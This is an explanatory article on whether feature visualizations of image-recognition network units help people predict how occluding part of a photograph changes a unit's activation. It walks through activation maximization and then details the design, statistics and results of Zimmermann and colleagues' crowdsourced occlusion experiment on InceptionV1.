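# Do feature visualizations help people predict how changing an image changes a network unit's response?

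## What are feature visualizations, and why were they expected to show causes?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that shows what one small part of an image-recognition network responds to. A computer produces it by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels until that part of the network responds as strongly as possible. The result often looks like something recognizable, such as a field of curves or a patch of fur. Feature visualizations are among the best-known tools of interpretability research, which tries to make the inner workings of neural networks understandable to people. Much of their reputation rests on researchers' claim that they show what causes the network to respond, whereas ordinary photographs show only what happens to be present when it responds.

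Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made that claim testable in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They reasoned that if the synthetic image gives a person causal insight, the person should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when somebody covers part of a photograph. Whether this test is fair depends on what the network computes and how the synthetic image is made.

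### Layers, units and activations

An image-recognition network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories. In most work on feature visualization, the categories are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network computes the scores through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up and, in the usual design, replaces any negative total with zero. The weights are set during training and fixed afterwards, so the same photograph always gives the same numbers.

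Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional, so a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This produces a grid of numbers called a channel. If the weights detect curves, the numbers are large where the image has a curve and small or zero elsewhere. Zimmermann and colleagues call the channel a *unit* and the average of its numbers the unit's *activation* for that image. Other researchers use "unit" to mean a single position in the grid, or the score for a whole category.

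InceptionV1, the Google network that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, has more than 5,000 channels, according to the online textbook chapter *Learned Features*. Channels in the early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, and channels in the later layers to objects or parts of objects. Nobody chose what each channel would respond to, so researchers have to work it out.

### How activation maximization works

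The idea of feature visualization comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex while showing it images, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at certain orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes feature visualization as the same search for a "preferred stimulus" in an artificial network. The search is easier there because a researcher can calculate how the response depends on each pixel instead of trying one picture after another. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced this calculation as *activation maximization* in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, and tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide.

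The computer first fills an image with random values and passes it through the network, which gives the unit some activation. It then works out the gradient, which states for every pixel value how much the activation would rise or fall if that value went up by a tiny amount. Every pixel moves a short distance in the direction that raises the activation:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

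Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a(x_t)$ is the unit's activation for it, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The steps repeat until the activation stops growing or a set number is reached. The activation may stop growing at a local maximum, below the highest value the unit can reach. Training uses the same calculus to fit the network's weights to images, whereas activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that did most to popularize the technique, used 2,560 steps for most of its images.

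In this basic form, the procedure fails to produce images that people can interpret. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, the input size of the network in most of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, has about 155,000 adjustable numbers, and many settings of them excite a given unit without resembling anything. One of their examples gets a very high "bell pepper" score from the network but looks like coloured static to a person. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, in which a slight change to a photograph of a school bus makes a network label it an ostrich. They show how the network really responds, but nothing like them appears in the photographs it ordinarily handles.

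Researchers therefore add *regularization*, a general name for devices that steer the search toward images a person can interpret. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the usual form of the problem, which for a single unit is:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

$R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and the researcher chooses the number $\lambda$ to set the penalty's weight. "Arg max" means the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, and that image, $x^*$, is the feature visualization. If $\lambda$ is zero, the search produces static again, and if it is very large, the penalty outweighs the activation and the image reveals little about the unit.

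*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used an early penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values, to make images for whole categories. A common later choice, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so it penalises speckle much more than smooth areas. It also discourages sharp edges, which may be what the unit responds to. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that no one has a formula for what makes an image natural, so every $R$ is a stand-in for one.

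Some regularizers work without a penalty. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted, scaled and rotated the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns robust to small movements could build up. They also described the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which reduces fine-grained noise. A stronger method trains a second network to generate realistic pictures and searches only among the pictures that network can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the unit and which reflect the generator. Later methods, including Fel and colleagues', replace the penalty with a fixed constraint. Recent work such as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the basic method.

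### The case for optimizing instead of searching

A simpler alternative to feature visualization is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These are the unit's *natural exemplars*, and researchers commonly look at the top nine. They need no regularization because they are already natural images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that the exemplars also show variety, and that a researcher can go further down the ranking to see what activates the unit only moderately.

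Photographs are hard to interpret because they usually show several things together. Erhan and colleagues noted in 2009 that perhaps only some parts of a top-ranked image contribute to the high activation, and that it is not easy to tell which by inspection. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch is responding to the bird or the branch. More photographs help only if some show one without the other.

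Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimization is worth the effort because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate this with dogs. Suppose one unit responds to dogs' eyes and another to dogs' whole faces. Photographs that show a dog's eyes nearly always show its face too, so the two units may well have much the same exemplars, and a person who sees only those cannot tell the units apart. Activation maximization starts from noise, which contains neither eyes nor faces. Drawing an eye raises the first unit's activation, but drawing a muzzle around it does not, so the gradient does not push the image toward a muzzle. Adding a muzzle does raise the second unit's activation, so the two feature visualizations should differ even if the exemplars are much the same.

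Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) make a stronger claim in *Zoom In*. Discussing units that respond to curves, they argue that feature visualization demonstrates a causal connection, because the optimization put each part of the picture there to raise the unit's activation. Feature visualization is the first of seven kinds of evidence they offer about these units. The second is natural exemplars, real images used to check how the unit behaves and whether it also responds to things other than curves.

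The argument is good when only the activation shapes the image, but that procedure produces images that look like static. Adding a regularizer means that some of what a person sees comes from the regularizer, and this matters more as the regularization gets stronger. For example, a generator trained on photographs, where eyes appear in faces, may well add a face around an eye even if the unit responds only to the eye. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but produces images remote from real use, while strong regularization produces realistic images but reintroduces the correlations.

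A single image that maximally excites a unit may also fail to show other things that excite it. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose single optimized image shows two eyes and downward curves. A viewer would guess that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they revised the guess to fur texture. The unit's exemplars were broadly consistent with this revised guess, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. However, rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details, and the example they give of such a detail is eyes.

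Some units don't fit any single description. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, with nothing obvious shared by all three. Partly for this reason, some later studies examine *sparse autoencoder features* instead of channels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe another network's internal activity with only a few active components at a time. Each component, or feature, corresponds to a direction in that activity, meaning a particular weighted combination of the network's activation values.

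Feature visualizations may still convey causes despite these doubts, but how the images are made can't settle whether they do. It also can't show whether people draw the right conclusions from looking at the images, which is a separate question that Zimmermann and colleagues raise.

### Interventions and causal understanding

An *intervention* is a change someone makes to one thing from outside to see what happens to another. The link between causes and interventions is old and fairly intuitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* cites a 1979 textbook on experimental design, in which Cook and Campbell say causation implies that a person can make one factor vary by varying another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the idea a mathematical form. He distinguishes three levels of causal question, which *Measuring Causality* (2019) summarizes as association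 (what tends to go with what), intervention (what happens if someone acts) and counterfactuals (what would have happened had things been different). Taking paracetamol to see whether a fever falls is an intervention.

Pearl writes an intervention as $do(X=x)$, which means that someone sets $X$ to the value $x$ and overrides whatever would normally determine it (*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). The override matters for the dog photographs because the presence of a dog in front of the camera normally determines both the eyes and the muzzle in the picture. The two appear or vanish together, so intact photographs can't show which of them the unit needs. Painting a grey square over the eyes removes them but leaves the muzzle, and any change in the activation comes from what the square did to the picture.

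Zimmermann and colleagues, citing Pearl, treat the ability to predict an intervention's effect as central to causal understanding. For example, people who know that a dog's eyes drive a unit can predict that a square over the eyes will lower the activation more than a square over the muzzle, while people who know only that the unit responds strongly to pictures of dogs have no basis for choosing. Philosophers have objected that accounts of this kind are circular, since manipulating a thing is already a way of causing something. The objection matters little here, because nobody doubts that pixels cause activations, and the open question is whether a person can predict the effect. Predictions are also easier to check in networks than in medicine. A patient cannot both take a pill and not take it, but a researcher can run the same photograph with and without the square and measure the difference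 exactly.

### From explanation to prediction

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems had separately arrived at a similar test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field judged its methods largely by "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed tasks to measure whether an explanation helps. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an explanation, an input and the output, and must say how to change the input to get a different, specified output.

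Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for variants, and a common one reverses the question: the experimenter makes the change and the person predicts the new output. Hase and Bansal used this version in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to language models. In the 2026 paper, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, then predicts the model's new answer, first without an explanation and then with one. Because a predictor may do well from general knowledge alone, only the improvement between the two predictions is evidence that the explanation helped.

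Zimmermann and colleagues simplified the task further so that many people without training could do it. They showed participants two ready-made changes to one photograph and asked which would leave the unit more active. Psychologists call this format a *two-alternative forced choice*, in which participants must pick one of two options, only one of which is correct. Someone who guesses every time will be right about half the time, so scores look more impressive than they are. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$, so a score of 75% corresponds to knowing the answer only half the time. Doshi-Velez and Kim use the similar phrase "binary forced choice" for a different task, in which people see two explanations and pick the one they find better. This task measures preference, and people can prefer an explanation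 that doesn't improve their predictions.

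## How does the occlusion-prediction experiment work?

In the *occlusion-prediction task* that Zimmermann and colleagues ran, the left of the screen shows *reference images*, which serve as the explanation of one unit. The right shows a photograph that strongly activates the same unit and, below it, two copies of that photograph, each with a square patch over a different part. The participant has to choose which of these copies, called the *query images*, activates the unit more.

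On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues describe the task as choosing the copy that keeps the most of whatever seems important in the reference images. A participant therefore has to work out what the reference images have in common, find it in the photograph and judge which patch hides less of it.

### The network and its 18 units

The experiment uses InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. Most of the network consists of nine blocks called Inception modules, which Zimmermann and colleagues count as nine layers. Each module passes its input through four parallel branches and stacks their output channels. Three branches use filters that cover 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 positions, respectively. The fourth, the pooling branch, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood before filtering.

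The experiment covers one randomly chosen unit from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each layer:

| Layer | Unit in the 3×3 branch | Unit in the pooling branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mixed3a) | 189 | 227 |
| 2 (mixed3b) | 178 | 430 |
| 3 (mixed4a) | 257 | 486 |
| 4 (mixed4b) | 339 | 491 |
| 5 (mixed4c) | 247 | 496 |
| 6 (mixed4d) | 342 | 483 |
| 7 (mixed4e) | 524 | 816 |
| 8 (mixed5a) | 278 | 743 |
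| 9 (mixed5b) | 684 | 1007 |

Channels are numbered across all four branches of a layer. The numbers identify the right units only in the copy of the network that Olah and his co-workers used for their visualizations, because a copy with different weights would have unrelated channels at the same positions. That copy has 204 channels in one branch of mixed4a, instead of the 208 in the original design. Using it was fair to feature visualization, because nobody can blame a poor result on a network the method was never tuned for.

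The 18 units and much of the occlusion experiment's method come from an earlier study by largely the same researchers, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). In its *matching task*, people choose which of two different photographs activates a unit more, judging by likeness to the reference images.

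Choosing units at random matters because publications on feature visualization often show hand-picked units, which may be easier to understand than most. Still, the experiment covers only 18 of more than 5,000 units, and none are from the 1×1 or 5×5 branches. Zimmermann and colleagues considered it too costly to test every unit. The branches gave similar results in the matching task, which is mildly reassuring, but they could differ in another task.

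The computer reads each channel before the step that replaces negative values with zero, so a unit's activation for an image can be negative. This affects the numbers later on.

### Choosing the photographs

The photographs come from 599,552 images chosen at random from the ImageNet training set, a little under half of the total. Using a subset saved computing time. The computer resizes each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, keeps the central 224 by 224, and records the unit's activation. It then ranks the photographs by that activation.

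The query images come from the top 20 photographs and the natural reference images come from those ranked just below, so no photograph is used for both. An *image set* is one photograph for the queries and its reference photographs. To keep the sets about equally strong, the procedure of Borowski and colleagues divides the ranking into bands of 20 photographs, shuffles each band and gives every set one photograph from each. Twenty sets of ten photographs use the top 200, or roughly one photograph in 3,000.

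Zimmermann and colleagues generated 20 sets for each of the 18 units and used ten sets per unit, giving 180 different photographs for the main trials. Because each unit has ten sets, one odd photograph cannot decide its result.

### Making the query images

The patch measures 90 by 90 pixels, which is 40% of the image's side and about 16% of its area. Its colour is the average of the pixels it covers. The computer tries the patch at every possible position, passes each version through the network and keeps the two positions that give the lowest and the highest activation. Write $x$ for the intact photograph, $x_p$ for the photograph with the patch at position $p$, and $a$ for the unit's activation. The two positions are then:

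$$p_{\min} = \arg\min_p \, a(x_p), \qquad p_{\max} = \arg\max_p \, a(x_p)$$

If the patch moves one pixel at a time, it has 135 possible positions along each side and 18,225 in all. The copy with the patch at $p_{\max}$ is always the correct answer.

Zimmermann and colleagues chose the two positions for the coloured square that give the largest difference in activation on the same photograph. They wanted participants to do as well as possible, so they made the signal as clear as a patch of this size allows. The search doesn't keep the two positions apart, so the patches can overlap.

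Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn gives a unit an activation of 10. Covering the dog's face with the patch lowers the activation to 4, the lowest value for any patch position. Covering a corner of the lawn lowers it only to 9, the highest value for any position. The participant sees both copies without their activations, and the correct answer is the second copy, where the face is still visible.

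To describe how far apart the copies are, Zimmermann and colleagues use the *relative activation difference*, which is the difference between the copies' activations divided by the activation of the intact photograph:

$$d = \frac{a(x_{p_{\max}}) - a(x_{p_{\min}})}{a(x)} = \frac{9 - 4}{10} = 0.5$$

The division is needed because some units produce much larger activations than others. A value of 0.5 means that moving the patch from one place to the other changes the activation by half its value for the intact photograph.

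The relative difference can exceed 1. If the patch over the face had lowered the activation to −2, the difference would have been 11 and the relative difference 1.1. In the experiment, the relative differences varied widely even though every photograph was among those that activated the unit most strongly. The score does not depend on the relative difference, so a wrong answer would have counted just as much if the copies' activations had been 8.8 and 9, a relative difference of 0.02.

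### The five kinds of reference images

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the task in five conditions that differed only in the reference images. Participants in four conditions saw nine reference images per trial, and those in the fifth saw none.

Only the *synthetic* condition tests the claim about causes. Its reference images are nine feature visualizations of the unit, made with the method and settings of *Feature Visualization* and also optimized to differ from one another.

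Borowski and colleagues found that these synthetic images nearly always gave activations about ten times as large as natural images did. They tried to match the activations by stopping the optimization early, at the level of the natural images, but the resulting images had low contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Comparing synthetic with natural reference images therefore also means comparing very extreme activations with less extreme ones.

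The *natural* condition uses nine natural exemplars, the photographs ranked just below those used for the queries. If feature visualizations show causes better than natural exemplars do, participants who see synthetic images should predict the patch's effect better than participants who see these photographs.

When the reference images are natural photographs, participants might be able to answer without understanding the unit. For example, if the reference photographs and the query photograph all showed beagles, a participant could just look for the beagle. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore counted how many reference photographs had the same ImageNet label as the query photograph, and found little overlap.

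In the *mixed* condition, participants saw five natural exemplars and four feature visualizations. Photographs are easy to recognize and feature visualizations are supposed to be precise, so the combination might work better than either alone. Researchers also often look at both together when they study a unit.

The *blurred* condition uses the same photographs as the natural condition, but only one patch of each stays sharp. That patch is the same size as the one in the query images, and the computer places it where it leaves the unit most active. The blur hides details elsewhere but still gives a general impression of the scene. These images are roughly the reverse of the query images, since they show one important patch and obscure the rest. They should help with the main weakness of ordinary photographs, which is that the participant has to guess which part matters.

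In the *no-reference* condition, which is the baseline for the other four, participants see only the query images. They can probably still beat chance by assuming that a unit responds to the most prominent object in a picture.

### What participants were told and did

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They admitted workers from six English-speaking countries so that everyone could follow the instructions. Because many would know nothing about machine learning, the instructions describe a machine that "favors" certain images and do not mention units or activations. Participants pick the image that the machine favors more.

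The instructions explain one easy example in detail. The unit's feature visualizations look like birds, and the photograph shows a bird, a dog and some water. The researchers placed the patches by hand, covering the bird in one copy and the dog in the other. The unit responds more strongly to the copy in which the bird is still visible.

Participants then practice in blocks of four trials, drawn at random from ten that the researchers considered easy. They learn after each trial whether they were right, and they get a new block until they answer all four trials in a block correctly. The no-reference group does not have to meet this standard, because there is no obvious right answer without reference images.

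The main part has 21 trials in random order. Eighteen are real trials, one for each unit, and three are *catch trials*, which are so easy that anyone paying attention should get them right. Easy reference images could not make the answer obvious to the no-reference group, so in that group's catch trials the researchers replaced the less active copy with an occluded image made for a different unit.

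Participants choose one of the two query images by clicking a confidence rating of 1 ("not confident"), 2 or 3 ("very confident") under it. The software also records how long they take. Participants get no feedback in this part, so they cannot learn about the units by trial and error. The correct image appears on a random side. Between trials, participants press a "Continue" button in the middle of the screen, which keeps the mouse from starting nearer to one answer.

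The whole session took about three and a half minutes on average in the no-reference condition and a little over six and a half minutes in the others. Participants earned $0.70 and $1.95 respectively, or about $12 and $18 an hour.

### Who saw what

The analysis includes 50 participants per condition, five for each of the ten image sets. Each participant took part in only one condition, which is called a *between-participant* design. Borowski and colleagues had instead tested a small number of people in the laboratory, each of whom completed all the conditions.

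The between-participant design makes comparisons between groups noisier because some people are better at the task than others. However, it keeps the sessions short, and nobody sees the same photograph again with a different explanation. Researchers can also add a condition later without collecting the old data again.

Zimmermann and colleagues also wanted to know how well people could do if they fully understood the task and were sure to try hard, so the two first authors, Zimmermann and Borowski, served as experts. Each completed all ten image sets in all five conditions. They both started with the no-reference condition. One then did the synthetic condition before the natural one, while the other did the reverse, and both finished with the mixed and blurred conditions. They had already labelled the main object in the query photographs for a separate analysis.

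The experts therefore saw every photograph many times, which may have helped them in the later conditions, although the main trials gave no feedback from which they could have learned the answers. Two people who designed the experiment are also a very small and unusual sample. Their scores are useful as a rough ceiling for human performance but much less useful for comparing conditions.

### Screening out careless answers

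Online workers may click through a task as fast as they can. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore fixed five rules before collecting the data, and discarded everything from a participant who broke any of them. A participant had to:

- complete a perfect practice block within five attempts
- get at least two of the three catch trials right
- choose each side of the screen at least once
- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions (15 in the no-reference condition)
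- take between 90 and 900 seconds for the whole experiment (between 40 and 900 in the no-reference condition).

When someone failed, the researchers reposted the task for another worker, posting it at most three times in total. They paid everyone who finished, whether or not their data counted.

The rules exclude most people who guess, but they are looser for the no-reference group. Someone who guesses on every trial has a 50% chance of getting at least two catch trials right and about a 28% chance of producing a perfect practice block within five attempts, so only about 14% of guessers would pass both checks. The practice rule does not apply in the no-reference condition, so half of the guessers there would pass. If many workers guessed, this would lower the no-reference score and make the reference images look slightly more helpful than they are.

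To further check the crowd workers, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the matching task on Mechanical Turk with 260 people, half of whom saw natural reference images and half synthetic ones. They chose this number to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. Like the laboratory participants, the online participants did better with natural images. Experiments with crowd workers can therefore detect a large difference between kinds of reference images, at least in the matching task.

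### Counting the trials

The analysis of the occlusion experiment rests on 7,350 trials:

$$(21 \times 50 \times 5) + (21 \times 20 \times 5) = 5{,}250 + 2{,}100 = 7{,}350$$

The first bracket covers the crowd's trials, with 21 for each of 50 participants in each of five conditions. The second covers the experts' trials. Two experts each worked through ten image sets, which makes 20 runs of 21 trials in each condition.

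These totals include the catch trials. Without them, the crowd gave 4,500 answers and the experts 1,800. In each condition, the crowd gave 50 answers for each unit and five for each pair of query images. With 50 answers, the margin of error (two standard errors) is around 13 percentage points for a unit on which people are right about 65% of the time. The experiment is therefore much better at comparing conditions across all 18 units than at ranking individual units.

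Zimmermann and colleagues report running more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowd participants. They analyzed the answers of 250 participants and discarded those of the other 73, or about 1,500 trials at 21 each. Practice trials, which many people had to repeat, probably make up most of the remaining 3,000 or so. The paper also gives a total of 24,439 trials and more than 81 hours of participants' time, which includes the pilot studies and the repeat of the matching task.

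Rerunning the experiment would take fairly little money and computing time. Payments for all these experiments came to $1,989, and generating the images took about 35 hours on one consumer graphics card. The code is public, with separate folders for generating the images, running the experiment on Mechanical Turk and analysing the answers, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Someone with a new visualization method could recruit 50 people for one new condition and compare them with the 2021 groups. People recruited years later may differ from the original participants, but a new no-reference group would show whether they do.

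## How much did the visualizations help?

Feature visualizations raised the crowd's accuracy from 60% to 67%. Natural exemplars raised it just as much, and the other two kinds of reference image came within a point of that. Zimmermann and colleagues give these averages for the crowd and the two experts:

| Reference images | Crowd accuracy | Expert accuracy | Crowd's time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
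| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 ± 0.5 s |
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 ± 1.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 ± 1.0 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 ± 1.0 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 ± 1.3 s |

The number after each ± is two standard errors. A standard error estimates how much an average would typically change if the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. The true average lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time.

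The final paper's abstract has 68% for the synthetic condition, while the main text, the results chart and Zimmermann and colleagues' project page all have 67%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### A gain of seven points

Out of 18 real trials, people without reference images got about 11 right on average, and people with feature visualizations got about 12. Per 100 answers, the group without reference images got 40 wrong, and the group with feature visualizations got about seven fewer wrong.

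The gain looks somewhat larger after correcting for guessing. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 60% corresponds to knowing it on 20% of trials, and 67% corresponds to 34%. But participants who saw nine images of what excites the unit were still in effect guessing on about two-thirds of the trials.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test to check whether chance could explain the differences. This test ranks the scores of two groups together and measures whether one group tends to rank higher. Each of the four conditions with reference images differed significantly from the no-reference condition (p < 0.05), meaning that a difference this large would turn up in fewer than one in 20 experiments if the images had no effect. No other pair of conditions differed significantly.

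These four significant results are weaker evidence than they look, because all four gains are measured against the same 50 people in the no-reference group. If that group was unusually poor at the task, all four estimates are too large. The experts' results reduce this concern, since experts also did worst without reference images and gained 6 to 11 points with them.

Feature visualizations therefore seem to help people predict the effect of a patch, but only a little. The claim that they show what causes a unit's response better than photographs do depends on the comparison with natural exemplars, not on the 60% baseline.

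### How large an advantage could the experiment have missed?

The synthetic and natural groups both averaged 67%, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of image are equally useful. A finding of no significant difference means the data are compatible with a true difference of zero, but also with many other values, which the error bars roughly indicate.

The standard errors are half the numbers in the table, so 2 points for the synthetic group and 1.5 for the natural group. Different people took part in the two conditions, which means their errors are independent and the squares add:

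$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

Two standard errors are then 5 points, so feature visualizations could be up to about five points better or worse than natural exemplars. This range is approximate because it is calculated from whole-number percentages. Zimmermann and colleagues also report an error of 5 points in their main text for one of the alternatives to feature visualizations, but 3 points in their chart. If the larger figure is correct and applies to natural exemplars, the range widens to about six points either way.

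Five points is a lot compared with a total gain of seven. The same calculation for the synthetic and no-reference groups puts the true gain from feature visualizations between about 2 and 12 points. If feature visualizations really added nine points and natural exemplars added four, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference between the two only about half the time. The true difference would have to be about seven points, as large as the whole measured gain, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Zimmermann and colleagues did this kind of calculation when planning their repeat of the matching task, but they report none for the occlusion task.

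The experiment rules out a big advantage for feature visualizations. A sample of this size would almost certainly have shown a ten-point advantage over photographs. On the same website, the gap in the matching task was much larger than that and favoured photographs. Anyone who expected feature visualizations to make the causes of a unit's activation clear, and photographs to leave them obscure, should probably have expected a difference of at least ten points. Halving the remaining uncertainty would require about four times as many participants, or 200 per condition.

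Zimmermann and colleagues make stronger claims in some places than in others. In their earlier workshop version, they write that feature visualizations give no "significant" advantage over the alternatives, which describes what the test detected. In the final abstract, they write "substantial" instead, which describes the size of the advantage and holds only if one considers five points insubstantial. They also write in the abstract that they "find no evidence" of better causal understanding, which is the most accurate description of the result. In their closing discussion, they go further and conclude that the method provides no causal understanding beyond what much simpler baselines offer. The data are compatible with that conclusion but do not establish it.

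The error bars may also understate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of units. All five conditions use the same 18 units and the same query photographs, so a difficult photograph lowers the scores in every condition rather than favouring one. But feature visualizations might help a lot with some kinds of unit and hardly at all with others. In that case, another random choice of 18 units could give a different result even with thousands of participants.

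### Were the participants trying?

Similar scores in four conditions probably don't mean that people barely looked at the reference images. People who ignored the images should have scored about 60%, like the people who had none. Zimmermann and colleagues give several other reasons to think that participants made an effort.

They put most emphasis on the two experts, who beat the crowd by one to six percentage points, depending on the condition. If carelessness had held the crowd back, the experts, who were careful and knew exactly what to look for, should have done much better, but they reached only 69% with feature visualizations.

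The experts' largest lead over the crowd was with natural exemplars, where they scored 73%. That is four points higher than they scored with feature visualizations, with an uncertainty of about six points, so it is not good evidence that photographs are better for experts. The result does make it less likely that feature visualizations contain information only experts can use. Seeing the same photographs repeatedly doesn't seem to have helped the experts much, since they did the mixed and blurred conditions last and scored no higher there than with natural exemplars.

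The crowd's reaction times also suggest that people looked at the reference images. Participants took about four seconds per trial without them and between six and nine seconds with them. This is weaker evidence, because looking at nine extra images takes time even if someone learns nothing from them. The blurred photographs were the slowest, at nine seconds, although Zimmermann and colleagues had designed them to highlight the important part of each picture. The extra time did not make people more accurate. Participants were about a second faster with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations, but the error bars are too wide to be confident of that difference.

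Some participants left comments such as "It was engaging" and "I did my best". People who were not paying attention are less likely to write comments, but a few such comments are weak evidence that the 250 participants as a group paid attention.

Zimmermann and colleagues plotted people's confidence ratings separately for correct and incorrect answers, but they report no averages and draw no conclusions from the ratings. A fuller analysis could have shown whether feature visualizations made people more confident without making them more accurate. If so, researchers would have reason to distrust their own impressions of these images.

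### Did people who saw the same images agree?

Two groups can be equally accurate and still be right about different photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also compared people's answers trial by trial, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, suppose two people are each right on two-thirds of the trials and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right on 4/9 of the trials and both wrong on 1/9, so they will agree on 5/9, or about 56%. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means people systematically disagree.

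Zimmermann and colleagues calculated kappa for pairs of participants and averaged the results. They also compared participants with several simple rules for choosing an answer. One, the *saliency* rule, uses a computer model of where people look in a picture to pick the copy whose patch hides the less eye-catching part.

| Reference images | Agreement within the group | Agreement with the natural group | Agreement with the saliency rule |
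|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Synthetic | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| Natural | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| Mixed | 0.29 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
| Blurred | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.06 |

All the agreement values are well above zero, so people were not simply guessing, but they are low enough to leave a lot of room for individual judgment. The highest, 0.40, is between people who saw natural exemplars and the saliency rule. People probably agreed more with a rule than with each other because a rule always gives the same answer for the same pair of images, while two people who have the same tendencies will still sometimes differ.

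The most striking result is that people who saw feature visualizations agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.14, half the 0.28 for people who saw no explanation. In the example above, those values mean agreeing on about 62% and 68% of trials. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people take more consistent information from natural images because they are more used to them. That would explain why the natural group agreed more than the synthetic group, but not why people with no reference images did too. Perhaps people without reference images all rely on the same cues in the photograph, such as its most prominent object. Feature visualizations may lead people to rely on different cues instead, because each person sees something different in the visualizations.

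This is some evidence against the idea that feature visualizations isolate the cause of a unit's activation in a way people can understand. If they did, participants should have agreed on the answers, and those answers should usually have been correct. Participants in the synthetic group also agreed slightly more with the natural group (0.22) than with each other. We would expect this if both groups found roughly the same trials easy or hard, but the synthetic group answered less consistently.

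### Easy units and hard units

Accuracy depended much more on the unit than on the kind of reference image. For most units, people did only slightly better than chance or close to the overall average of 67%, but for a few they did very well. The average is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on any particular unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the range of difficulty with two units from the pooling branch. The easy one, in layer 8, seems to respond to yellow and black together. This combination is fairly easy to spot in the reference images, though the photographs show quite different things, and it is also visible in the query images. A participant can notice the colours on the left of the screen and then look for the copy on the right where more of them remain.

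The hard unit is in layer 2. Its feature visualizations, natural exemplars and query images don't make clear what it responds to. It is the only unit for which accuracy was clearly below chance, so people were following a misleading cue. One possibility is that the unit responds to a simple texture, as many units in early layers do, and that this texture may be in the background, while participants preferred the copy that still showed the main object.

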